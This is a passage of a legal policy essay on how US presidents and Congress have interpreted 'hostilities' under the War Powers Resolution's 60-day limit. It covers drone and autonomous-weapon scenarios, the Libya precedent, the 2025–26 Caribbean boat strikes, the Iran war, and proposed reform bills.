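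Dickinson wrote in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons might still be decades away. By April 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the Pentagon was moving aggressively to field military AI, and its head had called for adoption at "wartime speed". The advocacy group wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in the use of lethal force. That rule would not solve the war powers problem. A president could still start an unauthorized war in which a person approved every strike, because human approval of strikes is separate from congressional authorization of the war.

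### Casualties and political resistance

The premise that putting troops in danger is politically risky is older than the drone debate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military robotics might enable conflict while reducing costs* (2019) argues that autonomous weapons change that risk. Walsh, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, quotes the military analyst Peter Singer on politicians who no longer face the consequences of "the condolence letter". Corn calls the effect a dilution of political risk.

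The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tested part of this idea in 2016. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) compared attitudes to drones and crewed aircraft among experts and the general public. CNAS recruited 259 members of the American public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They said whether they approved of sending an aircraft into a potentially hostile area, of shooting down an adversary's aircraft, and of escalating after an adversary had shot down one of their own. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 percent of those surveyed were willing to deploy drones in contested territory, and that the choice between drones and crewed aircraft significantly affected decisions to start or escalate a conflict.

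This is modest evidence for a claim about war powers. The sample of the public was small and not nationally representative, and flying a drone into disputed airspace is a much smaller step than bombing a country for two months.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that earlier studies may have overstated how much drones increase support for fighting because of the way they measured the effect. Leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would face unusual danger, so a person who reads that the president is using drones may picture a different conflict from someone who reads about soldiers. Their answers would partly reflect that difference. McDonald and Walsh used three survey experiments to extend an earlier design by Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, who called the effects "important but nuanced" in *Drones and Support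 for the Use of Force*.

The 1999 Kosovo war suggests that conventional airpower could already give a president much of the room to act alone that drones might give him. The campaign lasted 78 days. American aircraft flew 23,208 of its 37,000 sorties, and no American died in combat. Drones were used only for surveillance and to help find targets. In the House, a resolution to authorize the airstrikes failed on a 213 to 213 tie, and a declaration of war was rejected by 427 to 2, yet Congress did not stop the bombing. Dickinson counts Kosovo as an early example of technology and contractors giving a president more room to act alone.

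Low casualties can also make it easier for Congress to cut off money for a war, if Spiro was right that members do so more readily when they do not fear stranding soldiers. The House refused to cut off money for Libya, but a large minority voted to do so, so the chamber was hardly indifferent to a war without American deaths. The evidence supports a weaker premise than scholars often use. Safer weapons probably make it easier to begin a war, but their effect on Congress's willingness to end one is uncertain.

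### Four hypothetical operations

No court has ruled on how the 60-day clock applies to operations like the four below, so the conclusions about them are analysis, not settled law. These conclusions assume that Congress has not authorized any of the operations and that the weapons count as "Armed Forces".

In the first case, a remotely piloted drone fires three missiles at a militia that cannot hit back. In the second, autonomous aircraft bomb hundreds of targets in another country over 30 days, with no American in range of that country's weapons. In the third, a Navy ship comes under repeated missile attack over several weeks, and its automatic guns shoot the missiles down. In the fourth, military hackers in the United States destroy equipment in a foreign power grid.

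| Operation | House report of 1973 | Four-factor reading | Troop-risk reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few drone shots | Hostilities | Not hostilities | Not hostilities |
| A month of autonomous bombing | Hostilities | Probably hostilities, because of the means and the risk of escalation | Not hostilities, unless the enemy endangers US troops |
| A ship's automatic defences | Hostilities | Uncertain, because the crew is exposed but the mission and means are narrow | No exemption, because the crew is in danger |
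| A destructive cyberattack | Possibly hostilities, if armed conflict is a clear and present danger | Uncertain, depending on the damage and the risk of escalation | Not hostilities |

The House committee's definition and both executive readings disagree on whether the drone shots count as hostilities, but this matters little if the strikes end within a week, because there is nothing left to stop by the 60th day. The definition matters more if the president orders a few shots every month, because his lawyers can treat each strike as a separate event. The State Department's 1993 position on "intermittent military engagements" would support that argument.

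The autonomous bombing campaign shows most clearly how Koh's position differs from the troop-risk reading. It would destroy far more than the Libya strikes did, yet it would still not count as hostilities under the troop-risk reading. But even under the House committee's broad definition, the 60-day limit would not stop this campaign, because it ends after 30 days. The president would have to report to Congress within 48 hours but could then finish the bombing. If autonomy lets a military do in one month what once took three, the 60-day limit constrains the president less under every definition of hostilities. Whether the Constitution requires Congress to approve such a campaign would remain a question, but OLC's test for "war" also gives weight to duration and to the exposure of American personnel.

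The ship's defences resemble the Navy's Phalanx system, which automatically detects and destroys missiles that come too close. Dickinson notes that people often have only a brief chance to override systems of this kind. Oddly, this most defensive of the four operations is the only one that clearly falls outside the troop-risk exemption, since sailors are under fire. It also comes closest to the exchange of fire described in the 1975 definition. Past practice still gives a president room to deny that the 60-day clock has started, as the executive did during the tanker escorts of 1987 and 1988.

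The cyberattack fits the statute worst. No one fires a shot and no American leaves the country, so this is the case where it is most doubtful that "Armed Forces" have been introduced anywhere. The House committee's phrase "a state of confrontation" could cover the aftermath if the other country seemed likely to respond with force. Under the four-factor reading, much would depend on whether lawyers measured the means by the code or by the damage to the grid. Jensen's amendment would cover the attack as a violation of sovereignty, so Congress would at least receive a report, but the 60-day limit would still have no practical effect on an attack that took a few minutes.

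## How later presidents and Congress have treated the Libya reading

Koh told the Senate in 2011 that Libya involved an unusual combination of facts. Later presidents' lawyers had to decide whether to limit his four-factor reading to those facts.

### How a legal position becomes a precedent without a court

An executive-branch precedent is a legal position that later administrations cite as authority, although no court has endorsed it. It usually starts when a president wants to continue an operation past a deadline and his lawyers find a reading of the law that lets him. Courts dismiss the lawsuits, and Congress rarely has the votes to override a veto. The next administration's lawyers can then argue that the government acted on the reading and that neither of the other branches stopped it. The 1975 definition of "hostilities" gained its influence this way, and Koh quoted it in 2011.

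*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) describes a similar development in constitutional law, where practice since the Korean War has produced a norm that a president may invade a sovereign country without congressional authorization.

Koh's reading started with a handicap, because it had no OLC opinion behind it.

Presidents also have a reason to keep these interpretations out of court. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, argues that the executive can read the law generously only while its meaning is ambiguous, and a court ruling might settle that meaning. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide whether a president's action violates a statute, even in foreign affairs. Plaintiffs still need standing, and Anderson thinks service members sent into the fighting have a strong claim to it. Remote warfare puts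 few of them in danger, so it may also remove the people best placed to sue over the 60-day clock.

### Strikes that presidents reported anyway

After 2011, presidents kept reporting standoff strikes, which are launched from beyond the range at which the target can hit back, even though they could have stopped. In Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, Brian Finucane, who had been the State Department's lawyer for the Resolution under Obama and Trump, notes that Obama reported strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016 and Trump reported strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. Bill Clinton had likewise reported Tomahawk missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. According to Finucane, the executive treated all of these strikes as hostilities.

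These reports are better evidence against the troop-risk reading than against Koh's. Koh never argued that every strike without American casualties fell outside the law, and Obama had reported the opening attacks on Libya. The Yemen strikes are also not a clear example of force without risk to Americans, because the Houthis had first fired missiles at American warships. All of these strikes were over within days, so treating them as hostilities required no more of the president than a letter to Congress.

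The longer campaigns are better evidence, since Obama and Joe Biden had reason to use Koh's argument and chose others. When Obama began bombing the Islamic State in 2014, he sent Congress a series of reports, some only days apart, that treated the strikes as separate incidents. If each incident is over when the president reports it, each new one starts a new 60-day period. Obama then switched to claiming authority under the law Congress had passed in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Biden filed repeated reports on strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria between October 2023 and January 2024. In Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Bridgeman and Finucane trace the practice of reporting strikes as separate incidents, which Finucane calls "salami-slicing", to Reagan's clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988.

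In its conflict with the Houthis, the Biden administration drew on a 1980 OLC opinion suggesting that strictly defensive action might not "introduce" forces into hostilities, as Finucane explained at the seminar described by Brookings. A president who uses any of these arguments does not have to claim that bombing people who cannot shoot back is exempt from the War Powers Resolution.

### Support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen

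The first Trump administration came closer to the Libya reading in its position on Yemen, where the United States refueled aircraft and supplied intelligence for a Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis. The Defense Department told Congress in 2018 that this support was not hostilities. Koh had made a similar argument about the support missions in Libya, but it was easier to defend for Yemen because American aircraft were not carrying out the coalition's airstrikes.

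In 2019, both chambers of Congress passed a joint resolution whose text rejected the executive's interpretation. It ordered American forces out of hostilities in Yemen and specified that "hostilities" included refuelling foreign aircraft on missions in the Yemeni civil war. The vote was 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate's 53 to 45 vote to override him fell well short of two-thirds, so the interpretation survived.

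### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, in Trump's second term, the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs. Trump reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, in a letter he called "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". The resolution's 60-day clock would therefore run out on 3 November. By 2 November the military had carried out 15 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and killed 65 people.

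A few days before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would seek neither an extension nor Congress's approval, according to Daily Herald's *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn't apply to cartel strikes*. A senior official, speaking anonymously, defended this position to reporters by arguing that even at its broadest, the Resolution "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels in international waters were carrying out most of the strikes, too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to endanger Americans.

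That is the troop-risk reading. It makes decisive what Koh had treated as one limit among four.

| Koh's factor | Libya in 2011 | Boat strikes by early November 2025 | Part of the official's argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Support for NATO under a Security Council mandate | An American campaign without such a mandate | No |
| Exposure of US troops | No casualties and no significant threat, according to Koh | Crews unable to reach American forces, according to the official | Yes, as the deciding point |
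| Risk of escalation | No ground troops and no opposition from other countries in the region | Eight US warships in the Caribbean and public talk of attacks on land | No |
| Military means | About 90 strikes between the NATO handover and June | 15 strikes | Only in calling the strikes "precise", without a limit on their number |

The administration could have used Koh's argument, but by arguing from troop risk alone, it avoided having to show that the operation was limited in any other way. It had a fair case on military means, because American forces had carried out fewer strikes in two months than in Libya over a similar period. It would have been harder to show that the mission and the risk of escalation were limited. The United States was running the campaign itself, and Trump had said repeatedly that he might extend it to targets on land. In January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela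 and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro.

The 1975 definition of hostilities gives the administration some support because a speedboat's crew cannot fire back at a distant drone. Finucane, like Fisher in 2011, pointed to the bombing of Cambodia. He quoted Zablocki, one of the War Powers Resolution's architects, who thought the executive's arrogance about the bombing had helped the law pass.

Trump's report of 4 September is also awkward for his administration. Bridgeman and Finucane point out that no combat-equipped force had entered another country, so hostilities were the only ground on which the law required a report. If so, the administration treated the same kind of strike as hostilities in September but not in November. Trump did not cite section 4(a)(1), so he could answer that he reported the first strike only to keep Congress informed, but presidents almost never cite that section.

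The administration had also told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict", a category in the laws of war, with drug cartels. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) called this claim "seemingly incongruent" with the denial of hostilities. Koh had separated armed conflict from hostilities in the same way, so the objection applies to Libya too. Finucane answers that Libya was an armed conflict, whereas the people on the boats were civilians who were not at war with the United States.

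He summed up the administration's position as a rule that using "drones or any standoff weapon against someone who cannot shoot back" is not hostilities. Congress's fast-track procedures for ordering a withdrawal also depend on the word "hostilities," so he warned that the executive could declare a resolution against standoff strikes ineffective because there were no hostilities to end.

OLC wrote an opinion on the boat strikes, but what reporters have learned of it mostly concerns questions other than the Libya reading. A US official told the Washington Post that it argues the strikes do not amount to "war" under the Constitution. Congressional sources told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that it equates the cartels with terrorists and that Gaiser drew on it in his briefing. The administration let members of Congress see the opinion but did not publish it, according to Executive Functions'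 *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*. On 13 January 2026, the Justice Department released a redacted version of a separate opinion about the attack on Venezuela, according to Pompilio's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026).

The boat-strike opinion was still secret on 24 June 2026, when civil rights groups asked a federal court in New York to order its release. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer acknowledged that parts of the legal analysis could be released without revealing classified information. While the opinion remains secret, the public cannot tell whether Gaiser's office cited Libya as authority. The official's public statement did not mention Libya, and Finucane acknowledged that the resemblance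 might be unintentional.

The campaign has continued far beyond the 60th day. The strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another strike on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The campaign has still involved fewer strikes than the Libya operation, but it has lasted about twice as long.

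### The Iran war and the claim that hostilities had ended

Trump could not argue that the war with Iran, which he began alongside Israel on 28 February 2026, fell short of "hostilities" because it posed little risk to US troops. Iranian attacks across the region hit American bases, and 13 US service members had died by early May. Anderson thought the Libya argument, which concerned limited, low-risk air operations, was hard to reconcile with a war of that scale.

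Trump had reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day clock ran out on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and that the hostilities "have terminated". He openly conceded in the letter that hostilities had begun in February, which presidents usually avoid doing, but he treated the ceasefire as having stopped the clock.

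The facts fit this argument poorly. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April an American destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship before Marines boarded it. On 4 May the United States began an operation to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, in which American forces destroyed six Iranian military speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. He described the incidents as below the threshold of "major combat operations", but the Resolution does not use that threshold and covers both hostilities and imminent involvement in them. In a 1975 letter, the executive defined imminent involvement as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

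Earlier presidents who stopped and restarted the clock generally did so for incidents they could present as separate, and they sent Congress a new report for each. Anderson notes that Trump had not publicly filed a new report for the blockade, the ship or the Hormuz operation. On 3 June, while officials still maintained that hostilities were over, government watchdogs announced a legally required review of the war. In *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, Gardenswartz and Bull (2026) took the review as an acknowledgment that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days.

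The ceasefire collapsed in July. Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted the previous week, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026). *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock* (Ordoñez and Martínez, 2026) described the notice as an attempt to start a new 60-day period. Even that period would have ended by mid-September.

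This way of avoiding the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit depends on pauses in the fighting, not on the safety of American forces. Even if Congress or a court rejected both the four-factor reading and the troop-risk reading, a president could still declare a war over on the 60th day and report a new one when the bombing resumed.

### What Congress has done

Congress has voted many times since 2025 but has not forced an end to either campaign. The Senate rejected a joint resolution against the boat strikes 48 to 51 in October 2025, before the administration announced its theory. In December the House defeated a similar measure 210 to 216.

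Finucane's warning about the fast track nearly came true in January 2026, when Senate Republicans objected that a withdrawal resolution on Venezuela did not qualify for the fast track because no American forces were then engaged in hostilities there. Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to defeat the measure. The objection rested on the absence of current operations, not on the safety of drone strikes for American forces, but it used a dispute over "hostilities" to prevent a vote on withdrawal.

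The Iran war produced more opposition, partly, it seems, because of the 60-day limit. On 30 April Senator Susan Collins became the second Republican to vote for withdrawal, arguing that the war would become unlawful once it passed that limit. The resolution failed, 47 to 50. A week later Representative Tom Barrett, also a Republican, proposed authorizing the war with limits, including restrictions on ground forces and an end to combat before August. The Senate voted 50 to 47 on 19 May to advance a withdrawal resolution, but a vote on 16 June to bring another out of committee failed, 47 to 48 (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution*).

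A week later the Senate adopted the House's concurrent resolution 50 to 48, and the White House dismissed it. After the fighting resumed, the House narrowly passed a second resolution and the Senate rejected a similar one, as Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported on 23 July. On 24 September the Senate rejected another, 49 to 50. Four Republicans supported it, according to DeCamp's *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026).

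Unlike these measures, two bills from Biden's presidency would settle what "hostilities" means in the next conflict. The National Security Powers Act, which senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, defines hostilities as any situation involving lethal or potentially lethal force used by or against US forces. The definition applies in every domain, even if the force is remote or intermittent. It would cover the Libya drone strikes and the boat strikes, and it leaves no room for an exemption based on low risk to US troops. The reference to intermittent force would also make it harder for a president to divide one conflict into separate incidents.

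The bill does not mention autonomous weapons, but its definition of "hostilities" does not require a person to choose each target, so a bombing campaign by autonomous aircraft that the Air Force launched would count. The bill would reduce but not remove the doubt about whether a machine counts as "Armed Forces," because the force must still be used by or against US forces. That doubt could matter for a weapon that someone left in place months earlier. Computer attacks would count if they were potentially lethal, so an attack that damaged a power grid might qualify, but data theft would not.

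The rules attached to the definition would give it more effect. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, explain that the Senate bill and its House counterpart, the National Security Reform and Accountability Act, would cut off money for unauthorized hostilities unless they were defensive. Defensive action could continue for 20 days by default, instead of 60. Under these bills, a president could not fund even a month of autonomous bombing, which the current 60-day clock would not stop, unless he could call the campaign defensive.

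Finucane and Bridgeman doubt that Congress could soon override a veto of such an overhaul. At the May 2026 seminar, Bridgeman suggested putting a definition of "hostilities" into the annual defense bill instead, perhaps with a delayed effective date, so that members could vote for it without voting on Trump's war.
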